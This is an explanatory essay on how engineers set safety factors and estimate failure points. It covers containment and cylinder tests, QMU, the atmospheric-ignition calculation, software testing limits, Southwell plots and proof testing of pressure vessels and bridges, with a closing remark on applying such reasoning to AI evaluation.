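| NUPEC, alternative | 7.3–11.8 | Knuckle |
| Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute | above 4 | Top head |
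| ANPA, Italy | 10.9 | Top head |
| Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, India | 11.5–12.0 | Top head |
| **Test result** | **4.7** | **Edge of the thickened plate around the hatch** |

The highest prediction was about two and a half times the real failure pressure. The lowest predictions were close to the real pressure, and two of them were right about which part of the vessel would fail, but Hessheimer and Dameron report that the mechanisms behind them were apparently not what caused the failure. Metallurgists who cut up the model found that heat from welding had probably weakened the steel next to the weld. They also examined a smaller tear that nobody had foreseen, at a vertical weld beneath a notch in a stiffening ring. A prediction that gives the right pressure for the wrong reason is poor support for using the same method on another vessel.

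The concrete models leaked, while the steel ones tended to burst. A concrete containment has a thin steel liner to keep gas in, and the concrete holds the structure together after the liner tears. *Round-robin analysis of the behavior of a 1:6-scale reinforced concrete containment model* records that ten organisations in Europe and the United States independently analysed the model before Sandia tested it in July 1987. They predicted failure at pressures from 0.90 to 1.31 MPa, through leaking hatches, a torn liner or shearing at the base. Sandia stopped the test at 1.0 MPa, about three times the design pressure, because gas was pouring through a 22-inch (56 cm) tear in the liner.

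This time the range of predicted pressures included the result. The liner tore along a row of studs that anchored it to the concrete, next to a thickened plate. Some analysts had listed this kind of place, but many had not recognised the mechanism. Hessheimer and Dameron quote a later review that found the analysts had "a false sense of security" that the studs would give way before the liner did. They had also overestimated how much the wall would move at its base, and so expected the liner to tear there.

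Sandia's largest model was a quarter-scale concrete containment based on a Japanese plant. *Pretest Round Robin Analysis of a Prestressed Concrete Containment Vessel Model* (Luk, 2000) presented the predictions in August 2000, a month before the test. The timing matters because analysts in the steel tests had usually mispredicted where and how a model would fail, but could generally reproduce the failure once they had seen it. An analysis that fits a known result is therefore much weaker evidence than one made in advance.

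### Thin cylinders under compression

The gap between calculation and test was larger still for thin cylinders, such as the walls of a rocket tank. When something presses on the ends of such a cylinder, the wall can buckle suddenly, well before the metal itself is overloaded. For a perfect cylinder, the classical theory gives a buckling stress of about

σ = 0.6 × E × t ÷ r

where E is the stiffness of the material, t the wall thickness and r the radius. For steel, with E at 200,000 MPa and a radius 500 times the thickness, the answer is 240 MPa.

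When researchers began to crush real cylinders, some buckled at 10% of the theoretical load, according to NASA's *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (2020), the current edition of a guide known as SP-8007. Results varied widely even between nominally identical cylinders tested by the same person. The steel cylinder above, with a theoretical buckling stress of 240 MPa, could therefore collapse at 24 MPa.

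Theorists did not explain most of the gap until about 1950. A perfect cylinder can stay unbuckled up to the classical load, but it can also hold buckled shapes at much lower loads. A slight dent or waviness in the wall lets it jump to one of those shapes below the classical load. The small departures from a true circle that ordinary manufacture leaves therefore greatly reduce a cylinder's strength. The way a test rig holds the ends can also lower the buckling load, by half in some calculations.

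Designers could not wait for a complete theory, so they worked directly from the test results. They plotted the ratio of measured to classical load for many cylinders and drew a line along the bottom of the results. The height of that line is the *knockdown factor*, which is multiplied by the classical load to give the load a designer may count on. NASA published such factors in the 1960s, and engineers used them for the space shuttle's boosters and external tank and for the Space Launch System. Such a factor corrects for the model's error without explaining it, and it remains sound only while new cylinders are at least as good as those tested.

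NASA now considers the old factors too cautious for many modern structures, because they are based on cylinders made and tested with outdated methods. Researchers had to crush cylinders to learn that computer models generally predict a cylinder's buckling load to within about 5% when given careful measurements of its actual shape, thickness and loading.

### From the specimen to the structure

Most of these tests used surrogates, which may lack the feature that makes the real structure fail. For the last steel containment, teams that took the yield strength from tests on coupons, the cheapest surrogates, overestimated by 30 to 50% the pressure at which the whole wall would begin to yield. All of Sandia's steel models yielded earlier than predicted. Hessheimer and Dameron mentioned stresses left by forming and welding as possible causes but found no conclusive explanation. NASA likewise found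 in 2026 that strands of fibre did not represent the pressure vessels wound from them.

A coupon also lacks the structure's details, which can weaken the structure in ways that are hard to predict. A German laboratory applied oil pressure to round discs of containment steel. The plain discs failed at 4.3 MPa. Discs with a thicker patch in the middle failed at 2.8 and 3.2 MPa, about a third and a quarter lower, because the patch stretches less than the metal around it and concentrates the strain at its edge.

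A scale model can include such details, and scaling is simple when the pressure is steady. If every length shrinks to one-sixth and the materials stay the same, a given pressure produces the same stresses and strains as in the full-size building. Forces and leak rates shrink to one thirty-sixth, and engineers have to allow for this before judging whether a leak is acceptable. Sandia's last steel model was one-tenth of full size, but its wall was one-quarter of the full thickness so that the makers could use the real kinds of steel. This made the wall 2.5 times too thick for its diameter, so the design pressure had to rise by the same factor, from 0.31 to 0.78 MPa.

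Other features do not scale as well. Gravity stays the same, so the model's own weight puts too little stress on it, although this usually matters little beside the pressure of a severe accident. Welds, bolts and manufacturing tolerances can only be approximated at small scale. Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment Integrity Research @ Sandia* lists never knowingly ruling out a possible failure mode among the programme's guiding principles, but Hessheimer and Dameron admit that compromises over small details often do rule one out.

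They conclude that the strength of a model is at best an upper bound on the strength of a real containment, since a real one has more hatches, pipes and welds where strain can concentrate. The steel models held four to six times their design pressure and the reinforced concrete ones 2.5 to 3.5 times, but a plant's owner cannot claim those ratios for the plant. The old buckling tests underestimated strength, because the specimens were worse than the structures designers now build. Engineers need to know how a surrogate differs from the real structure to tell which way its result is biased.

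UFC 4-390-01 allows a builder to use somebody else's test results instead of testing a model to destruction or testing the actual vessel non-destructively. The earlier hull must have a comparable shape and identical material, and must have passed a test at more than the new vessel's design pressure. The builder is supposed to report any differences in geometry to the certifying authority. Tests of Sandia's simplest models suggest that even small differences can matter. Of two plain steel cylinders built to the same design, one burst at 0.93 MPa and the other tore beside its weld seam at 0.76 MPa. The weaker one had a wall about a tenth thinner, which accounts for only part of the gap.

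## How factors of safety are set, with and without a failure test

Designers cannot foresee every difference like the one between Sandia's two plain steel cylinders, so they apply a factor of safety to the service load. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) dates the earliest recorded use of the term to an 1858 manual by the engineer W. J. M. Rankine. In the 1860s the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts in tension.

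### What the factor has to cover

According to Hansson, engineers use a factor of safety to cover heavier loads or worse material than they foresaw, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown kinds of failure, and human error.

Engineers can measure how much loads and materials vary, but they cannot sample their own mistakes in the same way. When analysts wrongly expected the studs in a concrete containment to fail before its steel liner, more tests on samples of the liner's steel would not have corrected them. In *Generalizing the safety factor approach*, Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson (2006) find the same mixture of natural variation and ignorance in toxicology, although they saw no sign that the two fields had ever exchanged ideas. Toxicologists commonly divide the highest dose that did no visible harm to animals by 100, allowing a factor of ten for differences between animals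 and people and another ten for differences among people.

Space engineers also build up the total from parts. Under ECSS's *Structural factors of safety for spaceflight hardware* (2019), the designer of a metal satellite part starts from the service load and multiplies it by 1.25, the factor for the qualification test. At the start of a new development, the designer typically multiplies again by 1.2, because the mathematical model of the loads may be wrong. The factor of safety against breaking is a further 1.25:

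1.25 × 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.875

Once test measurements agree with the model, the designer can reduce the factor of 1.2 to 1.0, which lowers the total to 1.56. Joints typically need another factor of 1.2 because stresses there are hard to calculate. For launch vehicles, ECSS adds a factor for unknown kinds of failure and for untested areas. A part with a nominal factor of 1.25 may therefore have to withstand much more than 1.25 times its expected load.

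ECSS excludes "a lack of engineering effort" from what its factors of safety cover. This is consistent with Hansson's inclusion of human error, despite the apparent conflict, because a factor can cover mistakes that careful checking misses without replacing that checking.

### Whether probabilities should replace it

*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that engineers should specify the probability of failure instead of a factor of safety. Strength and load both vary, so their ratio has a distribution, and a single value such as 2 shows only roughly where that distribution lies.

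Two designs with the same factor of safety can carry very different risks. In the earlier proof-testing example, the average strength was twice the average greatest load, and an untested part had a 0.14% chance of failure. If the standard deviations of strength and load both double, the ratio of the averages is still 2, but the chance of failure rises to 6.8%.

Hansson replies that engineers rarely have enough data to know these probabilities at the extremes, where they matter. Suppose the greatest load has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and the measurements fit two common curves, the gamma and the lognormal, equally well. On either curve, the chance of a load above 1.15 is about 16%. The chance of a load above 2.0 is about 7 in 100 million on the gamma curve and 117 in 100 million on the lognormal, which is 17 times as high. The designer needs to know the chance of such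 extreme loads, and ordinary amounts of data are not enough to determine it.

One response is to use methods that do not depend on the shape of the curves. Elishakoff describes several in a book on safety factors and probability. Such caution can make a design more expensive. In the design with a 0.14% chance of failure, the average gap between strength and load is 2.98 standard deviations. Without assuming a shape, an engineer can conclude only that the chance of failure is at most 1 ÷ (1 + 2.98²), or 10%.

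Better data would not remove the possibility that the calculation itself is wrong, and it is hard to see how the calculation could include the chance of its own error. Hansson imagines a ship so unlikely to sink, according to a probabilistic analysis, that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. He argues that a good engineer would fit them anyway, because the analysis may contain a mistake, which would be disastrous.

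This is a good argument for having some reserve, but it does not help anyone choose between a factor of 2 and one of 10. A larger factor also adds expense and weight, and Clausen and colleagues point out that safety factors can bring risks of their own. In *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, Clausen and Cantwell treat such rules as ways to decide with incomplete data, not as definitions of the right decision. They suggest that people use the rules partly because they are simple and the decision cannot wait.

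Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both. Probabilistic analysis helps them set priorities and judge how effective a safety measure is, but in most applications it cannot give an objective probability of failure. Practice has moved towards a similar compromise. The *Safety Factors IEC 61400-1 ed. 4 background document*, on wind turbines, gives a basis for changing the load factor when a designer has better information about the site. Vrouwenvelder, in *Reliability based structural design*, says that a probabilistic approach should in principle handle every uncertainty, but that designers still add other protections, such as robustness. NASA still uses fixed factors, which it says experience has shown to be adequate, and approves probabilistic criteria only case by case.

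### Ratings for industrial pressure vessels

Ordinary industrial vessels need more reserve than spacecraft. HSE's *The response of large pressure vessels in the process industries* (2020) compares the pressure at which a vessel should burst with the greatest pressure that its design code allows. The lowest ratio for an intact vessel is 2.35, under the British codes. That figure comes from calculation. The stress around a cylinder is roughly

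stress = pressure × diameter ÷ (2 × wall thickness)

so stress rises in step with pressure. If designers keep the stress at the allowed pressure to 1/2.35 of what the steel can bear, the wall should burst at 2.35 times that pressure.

Damage reduces this reserve. A corroded vessel that has passed a fitness assessment may retain only 90% of its strength, which lowers the ratio to about 2.1. For a vessel with assessed cracks, HSE expects a ratio of at least 2.0, even if the permitted pressure must be lowered to achieve it. Undetected cracks or corrosion could reduce the ratio much further, and a fire can weaken the wall until the vessel bursts without exceeding its design pressure. The ratios do not apply to nozzles and bolted flanges, where stress depends on pressure in a more complicated way.

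HSE also found that different codes could allow stresses that varied by a factor of two, so a vessel's reserve of strength depends heavily on which code its designers followed. One American Petroleum Institute document assumes that a vessel will certainly fail at four times its design pressure. Some vessels have survived higher pressures and others have failed at lower ones, and HSE could not establish which experiments the assumption was based on.

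The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has a separate rule for parts whose strength nobody can calculate with confidence. Under Section VIII of its Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code, the maker may burst a full-size sample and divide the burst pressure by 4. The maker then has to correct for the sample's steel, which may be stronger than the minimum that later vessels will have:

allowed pressure = (burst pressure ÷ 4) × (specified minimum strength ÷ strength of the sample's steel)

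If a vessel burst at 180 bar and its steel was 10% stronger than the specified minimum, ASME's rule would allow it to work at 41 bar. Welded joints can reduce that figure further. A spacecraft designer using a factor of 1.5 could allow 120 bar. ASME's larger margin makes sense because the rating may rest on one specimen of a shape that is difficult to analyse.

ASME lets the maker stop the test before failure, at any pressure high enough to justify the rating the maker wants. If a rating of 30 bar is enough, the maker of this vessel can stop at 132 bar without learning that it would have held 180 bar. Stopping early results in a lower permitted pressure than testing to failure would, but users get the same protection.

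### The price of not testing

A spacecraft designer who wants to avoid a strength test usually has to make the structure stronger. Sandia National Laboratories' *Mechanical Specification* sets the factor for metal at 1.5 with a qualification or protoflight test and 2.0 without one. Other space standards have similar pairs of values:

| Structure | Set by | Factor if tested | Factor if only calculated | Extra strength |
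|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal satellite part | ECSS | 1.25 | 2.0 | 60% |
| Metal part | Sandia National Laboratories | 1.5 | 2.0 | 33% |
| Bonded joint | Sandia National Laboratories | 1.73 | 2.3 | 33% |
| Crew module with higher pressure outside than inside | NASA | 1.5 | 2.0 | 33% |
| Unpressurised glass on an uncrewed craft | NASA | 3.0 | 5.0 | 67% |

In a bar under simple tension, strength is proportional to the amount of metal in the cross-section. Raising the factor from 1.25 to 2.0 therefore increases the mass of a 10 kg satellite part to 16 kg. An operator with one satellite might accept the extra 6 kg to save the cost of a test. With twenty satellites the extra metal totals 120 kg, and a single test of the design would probably be cheaper.

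NASA warns that increasing the factor of safety "does not by itself justify" leaving out the test. The project must also give a reason to trust the calculation, such as a simple structure with well-known loads and obvious load paths, a close resemblance to an earlier structure that passed its test, or successful tests on the parts that are hardest to analyse. This option is not available for pressurised glass, and every flight article normally needs a proof test.

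These conditions matter because the extra strength is small compared with the worst prediction errors. The highest prediction of the failure pressure for Sandia's last steel containment model was 12 MPa. A designer who believed it and applied a factor of 2.0 would have allowed a service pressure of 6 MPa, but the model tore at 4.7 MPa. A larger factor for untested structures is reasonable only where engineers already have a record of predicting failure to within a few tens of per cent.

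### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

In 1992 the United States began a moratorium on nuclear test explosions. Its weapons laboratories still had to judge every year whether an ageing stockpile would work, and in the early 2000s they developed a method called *quantification of margins and uncertainties* (QMU). It resembles a factor of safety, except that the required margin depends on the engineers' uncertainty.

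A modern nuclear weapon has two stages, and the first must release enough energy to set off the second. Engineers estimate the energy the first stage will release and the minimum the second stage needs. The margin, M, is the difference between these figures. They then estimate the uncertainty, U, in both figures, and look for a ratio M/U well above 1.

In an invented example, the first stage should release 10 units of energy and the second needs 7, so M is 3. The estimate of the energy released could be wrong by 1.2 units, and the estimate of the energy needed could be wrong by 0.9. If both errors might be at their worst together, the engineers add them:

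U = 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1, and M/U = 1.4

If the errors are independent, it is unlikely that both will be at their worst, and the engineers can combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares:

U = √(1.2² + 0.9²) = 1.5, and M/U = 2.0

Now suppose the engineers discover that an old component may have changed with age, which adds a third possible error of 2.0 units. The ratio falls to 0.73 by simple addition, so the weapon fails, but only to 1.2 by the other method, so it passes. An ordinary factor of safety, 10 ÷ 7 or 1.43, would not have changed, because it does not take possible errors into account.

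The meaning of the ratio also depends on how cautiously the engineers estimated U. If U is one standard deviation of a normal distribution, a ratio of 2 implies a 2.3% chance that the first stage falls short. If U is two standard deviations, the same ratio implies a chance of about 0.003%. Critics of the factor of safety objected that one number cannot describe a distribution, and the same objection applies to M/U reported alone.

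A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the method in *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology for Assessing and Certifying the Reliability of the Nuclear Stockpile* (2009). It considered the framework sound and valuable but criticised how the laboratories applied it. The laboratories used different definitions and methods, and the committee wanted them to document their procedures better and do more work on estimating and combining uncertainties. Some of those estimates rest on expert judgement, which is hard for outsiders to check.

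The laboratories did have failure data. The United States had carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests by 1992, and some of the devices had released much less energy than their designers expected. Such results help to show where the failure point lies. QMU is therefore best supported for weapons similar to those already tested, which is consistent with NASA's exemption for a structure that resembles a tested one. Assessing a new design, or an old one after many small changes, would depend much more on the models.

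### Igniting the atmosphere

Physicists asked whether a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They feared that an explosion could heat nitrogen until its nuclei fused, releasing enough energy to heat the surrounding nitrogen and spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. No earlier test could help them answer the question, and they could not look for the failure point by experiment, because reaching it would have ended life on Earth.

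In the Los Alamos report *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller (1946) compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen adds energy to hot gas with the rate at which the gas loses energy as radiation. As long as the losses exceed the gains, the gas cools and the reaction dies out. They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor".

They made the calculation pessimistic by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react very readily, and called their own assumptions rather extravagant. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, but the factor between them fell rapidly as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV (over 100 billion degrees). Reaching that temperature would have taken a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than any then under consideration. Even then, they argued, the hot electrons would lose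 further energy by colliding with light, an effect not included in the 1.6.

A factor of 1.6 is close to what an aircraft designer would use, but the aircraft factor covers variations and errors that the designer has not calculated. The paper's calculation already included a pessimistic reaction rate, and 1.6 was the margin that remained. That margin therefore gives more protection than it appears to against an error in the reaction rate. It gives less protection against a process missing from the calculation. The paper, written a year after the first nuclear explosion, called further work highly desirable because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

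Weapons physicists later missed an important reaction. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo test expected an explosion equivalent to about 6 million tons of TNT. They thought that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing. It reacted, and the explosion was equivalent to about 15 million tons, 2.5 times the prediction. An error that large in the energy gains used in the atmospheric calculation would have exceeded its safety factor of 1.6. Bravo does not show that the calculation was unsound, though, because a bomb's fuel is much more reactive than air.

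Known physics is most useful for setting a safety factor when it gives a limit that holds regardless of the unknown details. Konopinski and his co-authors came fairly close to such a limit by assuming a high reaction rate instead of estimating the true one, but their result still depended on having included every important source of energy.

### Software and the gaps between tests

All of these methods assume that, within a range the engineers understand, a small change in load or design makes only a small difference. If a beam holds 10 tons and 12 tons, engineers can infer that it would have held 11. Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan (1990), in *Evaluation of Safety-Critical Software*, object that this assumption does not hold for software. A program can produce the right result for two inputs and fail on one between them, because a single instruction may send that input down a different path.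 Testers therefore cannot interpolate between test results, and they usually have no load that they can raise by 50% to create a reserve.

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, is an example. Its guidance software came from the smaller Ariane 4, where it had worked. One instruction stored a number related to sideways speed in a space that could hold values only up to 32,767. Ariane 5 flew a faster path, the number exceeded the limit, and the guidance system shut down. At 32,767 the software would still have worked normally, with no warning that it was about to fail. Testers could have exposed the fault by simulating the new flight path, but they would have needed to know to treat this speed as a load and increase it.

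Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered how far testing can go without interpolation. Testers can choose inputs at random, in the proportions that users will produce, and apply the same rule that requires 59 survivors out of 59 vessels. Parnas and his co-authors recommended random testing because it does not depend on neighbouring inputs behaving alike. But the most critical systems would need an impossible amount of testing. Aircraft makers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. Running many copies would shorten the wait, but the random inputs would still have to match real use.

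Physical structures do not always behave continuously either. Thin cylinders buckle suddenly, and some steels become brittle when cold. Engineers can still use safety factors because they know from experiments and theory roughly where these jumps occur. Ordinary software differs in degree, but the difference is very large, because there may be millions of places where its behaviour can jump and engineers have no general theory for identifying which ones matter.

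Engineers do build dependable software, using other evidence besides tests. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements. This verification is mostly done by code review, automatic analysis of the program and testing. Accidents have come instead from requirements that were wrong or incomplete. In the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for instance, the makers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor. This record answers the claim that critical software cannot be made safe, but it also shows that testing software against the wrong requirement gives no protection.

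Engineers can also restrict the conditions in which a system operates. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a *guard*, a separate, simpler component that checks the system while it runs and keeps it within a region where its behaviour is known to be safe. In a nuclear plant, for example, protection systems enforce limits on temperature and pressure. Engineers need strong evidence about the guard and the safe region, but can accept weaker evidence about the more complicated system. A guard works only if engineers can define the safe region using quantities the guard can measure.

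These replies apply less well to systems that learn their behaviour from data. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers verify conventional software largely by understanding how it works in every circumstance, and that this is seldom feasible for learned behaviour.

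## Estimating a failure point from measurements below it

Engineers can sometimes estimate how close an item is to failing, without breaking it, from a precursor that grows in a known way as failure approaches. They measure the precursor at several safe loads, then calculate the load at which it would grow without limit or reach a level known to be dangerous.

### Columns that bow before they buckle

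A slender column with a weight on top fails by bowing sideways. Leonhard Euler calculated the critical load, Pcr, at which a perfectly straight, elastic column begins to bow. Real columns are slightly bent from the start and bow further with each increase in load.

Suppose that the column begins with a bow of δ0 at its middle and that a load P adds a further deflection δ. The load acts on the whole bow, δ0 + δ, but the column's stiffness resists only the added part. At the critical load the stiffness can only just hold a bow of any size, so the two effects balance when

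P × (δ0 + δ) = Pcr × δ

Solving for the added deflection gives

δ = δ0 ÷ (Pcr/P − 1)

As P approaches Pcr, the deflection grows without limit. The tester usually doesn't know δ0, but dividing the first equation by P × Pcr turns it into a straight line:

δ/P = δ/Pcr + δ0/Pcr

A tester who plots δ/P against δ can therefore read the critical load from the slope, which is 1/Pcr. Engineers call this graph a *Southwell plot*. Here are readings from an invented column:

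| Load P (kN) | Added deflection δ (mm) | δ/P (mm per kN) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.0200 |
| 60 | 1.50 | 0.0250 |
| 70 | 2.33 | 0.0333 |

Between the first two rows, δ rises by 0.5 and δ/P by 0.005, so the slope is 0.01. The third row lies on the same line. The critical load is 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100 kN, though the tester stopped at 70 kN. The line also shows that the column started with a bow of 1 mm.

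*Applicability of the Southwell Plot to the Interpretation of Test Data* (Horton, Cundari and Johnson, 1971) traces the deflection formula to Thomas Young in 1807. The British researchers Ayrton and Perry used it in the 1880s to plot old tests on oak and wrought-iron struts, but other engineers virtually ignored their method until R. V. Southwell rediscovered it in 1932. Southwell applied it to Theodore von Kármán's tests of eight steel struts, and the critical loads he obtained agreed with Euler's theory to within about 2%.

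Southwell was not extrapolating far, because the highest load on each strut was at least 97% of the critical load he estimated. He also left out some of the readings at low loads because they were not accurate enough. The invented column shows why readings at low loads are a problem. If the tester had stopped at 30 kN and read the deflection there 0.02 mm too high, the readings at 20 and 30 kN would have given a critical load of 81 kN. The same error at 70 kN, combined with a correct reading at 60 kN, would have given 99 kN.

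Points that form a good straight line can still give the wrong answer. Ko (1987), in *Accuracies of Southwell and Force/Stiffness Methods in the Prediction of Buckling Strength*, examined a NASA test on a panel for a hypersonic aircraft wing. The panel, two shaped metal sheets welded together to form a row of tubes, buckled at 41,051 pounds (183 kN). Readings between 43% and 95% of that load lay on a neat line, from which the Southwell method predicted 55,184 pounds, 34% too high. A designer who divided this prediction by a factor of safety of 1.25 would have allowed a load higher than the one that buckled the panel. Even the readings from 96% of the buckling load upwards gave a prediction 31% too high.

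The likely reason is that the panel as a whole was bowing like a column when the walls of some tubes buckled locally. The deflection at the centre was an early sign of overall buckling, which would have come later. Ko had more success with a method that compares strain at particular places with a calculated limit for local buckling. On this panel, readings up to about half the failure load were enough for a reasonable prediction. But the engineer has to know which local failure to calculate.

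Horton and colleagues note that slight yielding in one small area, another departure from the simple theory, can change the slope, and that testers may not notice the yielding in the ordinary load and deflection readings. In *Some Thoughts on the Southwell Plot* (1967), Roorda found that the method's estimate can be too high or too low, depending on how the structure behaves just after it begins to buckle.

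### Counting neutrons before a reactor goes critical

Nuclear engineers use a similar extrapolation when they load fuel into a research reactor. Each neutron that splits an atom releases others, some of which split more atoms. The average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before is called k. When k reaches 1, the reactor is *critical*, meaning the chain reaction sustains itself.

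Below that point, every chain dies out, but a neutron source can keep starting new ones. Each neutron from the source leads on average to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

neutrons. This total is the multiplication, M. Its inverse, 1/M, equals 1 − k and falls to zero when the reactor becomes critical.

The operators add fuel a few elements at a time and divide each new neutron count by the count before they added any fuel to get the ratio M. Suppose that 1/M is 0.50 with 10 elements and 0.25 with 15. A straight line through these points reaches zero at 20 elements. The operators plot 1/M because the count itself rises more and more steeply, which makes it hard to extrapolate by eye.

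Real plots are curved, partly because an element at the centre of the core usually adds more to k than one at the edge, where neutrons escape more easily. The detector's position also affects the shape. If it is close to the source, many neutrons reach it without passing through fuel, so the first elements hardly change the count. The curve then stays high and drops steeply near the end, so early predictions overestimate the number of elements needed to reach criticality.

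Suppose 1/M is 0.50 at 10 elements and 0.30 at 15. The line now predicts a critical load of 22.5 elements. Operators who trusted it and went straight to 22 might pass the critical point. A common precaution is to add no more than half the fuel that the prediction allows and predict again. Here that means stopping at 18 elements. If 1/M has fallen to 0.12 by then, the new line reaches zero at 20.

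In fuel storage and other settings where no chain reaction is intended, engineers typically keep k at or below 0.95, which would be 19 elements in the straight-line example. The remaining 0.05 has to cover errors in the calculation, and engineers also have to check that mishaps such as flooding or a misplaced element will not use it up. Near the critical point, a small increase in k has a large effect on the multiplication, which rises from 20 at k = 0.95 to 100 at k = 0.99. If k is well above 1, the power can rise faster than anyone could respond.

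The law behind this method has been checked unusually thoroughly, because every reactor start-up crosses the threshold and so tests the prediction. A working reactor is supposed to be critical, and operators can bring it there safely with control rods because a small share of the neutrons appear seconds after the fissions that produce them, which slows the rise in power. A vessel's predicted burst pressure cannot be checked this way without destroying the vessel.

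### Carbon-fibre vessels under lasting pressure

Spacecraft often store gas in composite overwrapped pressure vessels, which are metal liners wound with carbon fibre and resin. Such a vessel may hold a steady pressure for years and then burst, a failure called *stress rupture*. The NASA study *Proof Test Screening as a Mitigation Against Stress Rupture Failure* (Parker and Prosser, 2026) reports no documented case in an operating spacecraft, but a burst would destroy the craft.

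Engineers have usually estimated the risk by holding specimens at very high loads, so that some fail within months, and extrapolating to lower loads and longer times. Parker and Prosser doubt that failures under such extreme loads are relevant to normal use. A proof test might give better assurance, since it removes the weak vessels. The main objection has been that it might also damage the survivors, so they compared the strength of specimens with and without an earlier overload:

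| | Strands of carbon fibre and resin | 7.5-litre vessels |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested to failure without the overload | 85 | 66 |
| Number tested to failure after surviving the overload | 155 | 44 |
| Overload ÷ service load | roughly 1.6 to 1.8 | 1.33 to 1.6 |
| Time under overload | 1 week | 15 hours to about 4.5 years |

When Parker and Prosser plotted the strengths, both groups of strands fell along one curve and both groups of vessels along another. They detected no weakening, although most of these overloads were heavier than a proof test and all lasted far longer. They do not report how small a loss of strength the comparison could have detected.

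Testing only survivors could hide some weakening. Of the 730 strands in the overload test, 22 broke while the load was rising, and the study counts them with the specimens that had no earlier overload. Another 48 broke during the week at full load, so they had no later strength to measure. If the overload had removed the weakest tenth of the strands and not harmed the rest, the survivors should have been stronger on average than an untouched group, by about 0.2 standard deviations if strengths are normally distributed. An equal loss of strength among the survivors could cancel that gain and make the two groups look alike. If the standard deviation is 5% of the mean strength, the hidden loss would be only about 1%.

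However, the average loss may not have been small. The 48 strands withstood the load when it was first applied and then broke under the same load, so the hold must have weakened them. Some survivors may also have been close to breaking. A proof test is much shorter and should weaken specimens less, but comparing groups cannot show how much a particular specimen weakened, because each one can be broken only once.

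The vessel comparison also cannot show whether the first overload did harm, because all the vessels, including the 66, had already been through two overloads, one of about 1.27 times the service pressure to stretch the liner permanently and one of about 1.26 times as a proof test. It shows only that a further, usually heavier overload did no detectable harm. The strands had no earlier loading, but NASA had already found that they were a poor guide to vessels.

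Parker and Prosser also draw on tests in which engineers listened for the faint sounds of fibres and resin cracking. A vessel that has been under high pressure stays quiet when refilled until the pressure nearly reaches its previous maximum. If that maximum was close to the bursting pressure, new damage may begin slightly sooner, at more than about 95% of the maximum. From this they infer that a vessel is safe while its strain stays well below the greatest strain it has survived.

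The inference leads to a check that engineers can make on the vessels that will fly. At constant pressure, the fibres slowly go on stretching, which engineers call creep. The engineers measure the strain in the proof test and the strain at service pressure, watch the creep for a while, and extrapolate it to the end of the vessel's life. They then compare two percentages:

reserve = (proof strain − service strain) ÷ service strain × 100

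creep = (end-of-life strain − service strain) ÷ service strain × 100

The vessel passes if the creep, multiplied by a safety factor, is less than the reserve. A proof factor of 1.25 gives a reserve of about 25%. In earlier tests on small vessels, the estimated creep over ten years averaged 3.3%, with an upper bound of 5.4%. Dividing the 25% reserve by the 5.4% upper bound gives a factor of about 4.6.

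The factor of 4.6 means that creep would have to be 4.6 times the upper bound to use up the reserve. It is not a factor of safety on pressure. At the upper bound, the strain after ten years would be 1.054 times the initial service strain, only about 16% below the 1.25 times that the vessel survived in the proof test.

The creep figures came from vessels held above their service pressure, because no measurements at service pressure were available. Parker and Prosser expect less creep at the lower pressure, which would make the factor cautious, but they want measurements on each design before anyone relies on it. The vessel must also operate in conditions like those of its proof test, since heat or radiation could weaken the material.

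For this check, engineers extrapolate the creep through time, but they need not extrapolate to a strain beyond any that the vessel has experienced. The check therefore relies less on theory than a Southwell plot does, but it does not estimate the burst pressure.

### When to stop loading a bridge

Authorities sometimes proof test an old concrete bridge because its drawings are missing or its calculated strength is too low for modern traffic. The testers increase the load in steps and measure strain, deflection and crack width. They stop when they reach the target load, or earlier if a measurement passes a limit called a *stop criterion*.

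To set such limits, researchers need to know how a concrete beam behaves as it approaches collapse. Eva Lantsoght and colleagues loaded reinforced concrete beams until they failed and compared measurements taken during loading with possible stop criteria. Suppose three beams in such a series collapse at 300, 320 and 340 kN, and their strain reaches a certain value at 190, 205 and 200 kN. At that strain, the beams are carrying between 59% and 64% of the load that breaks them. If a bridge behaves like these beams, stopping the test at the same strain should leave about a third of its strength unused, even if nobody knows that strength in kilonewtons.

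The comparison has to involve the same kind of failure. When a beam with a moderate amount of steel fails by bending, the steel yields and the cracks widen steadily, so the testers have time to stop. In a shear failure, a diagonal crack can spread through the beam with little warning. Limits from bending tests might allow too much load on a bridge that is weak in shear, so researchers look for separate criteria for shear.

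### What the extrapolation depends on

All of these methods need a law linking the precursor to failure, and someone must have checked that law by taking similar items to failure. The law must also remain valid between the highest measurement and failure, and the precursor must relate to the type of failure that happens first. The deflection of Ko's wing panel followed a straight line almost to the end, but the panel failed in a different way from the one the line described. The same requirements would apply if developers wanted to use measurements inside AI models to warn of dangerous abilities.

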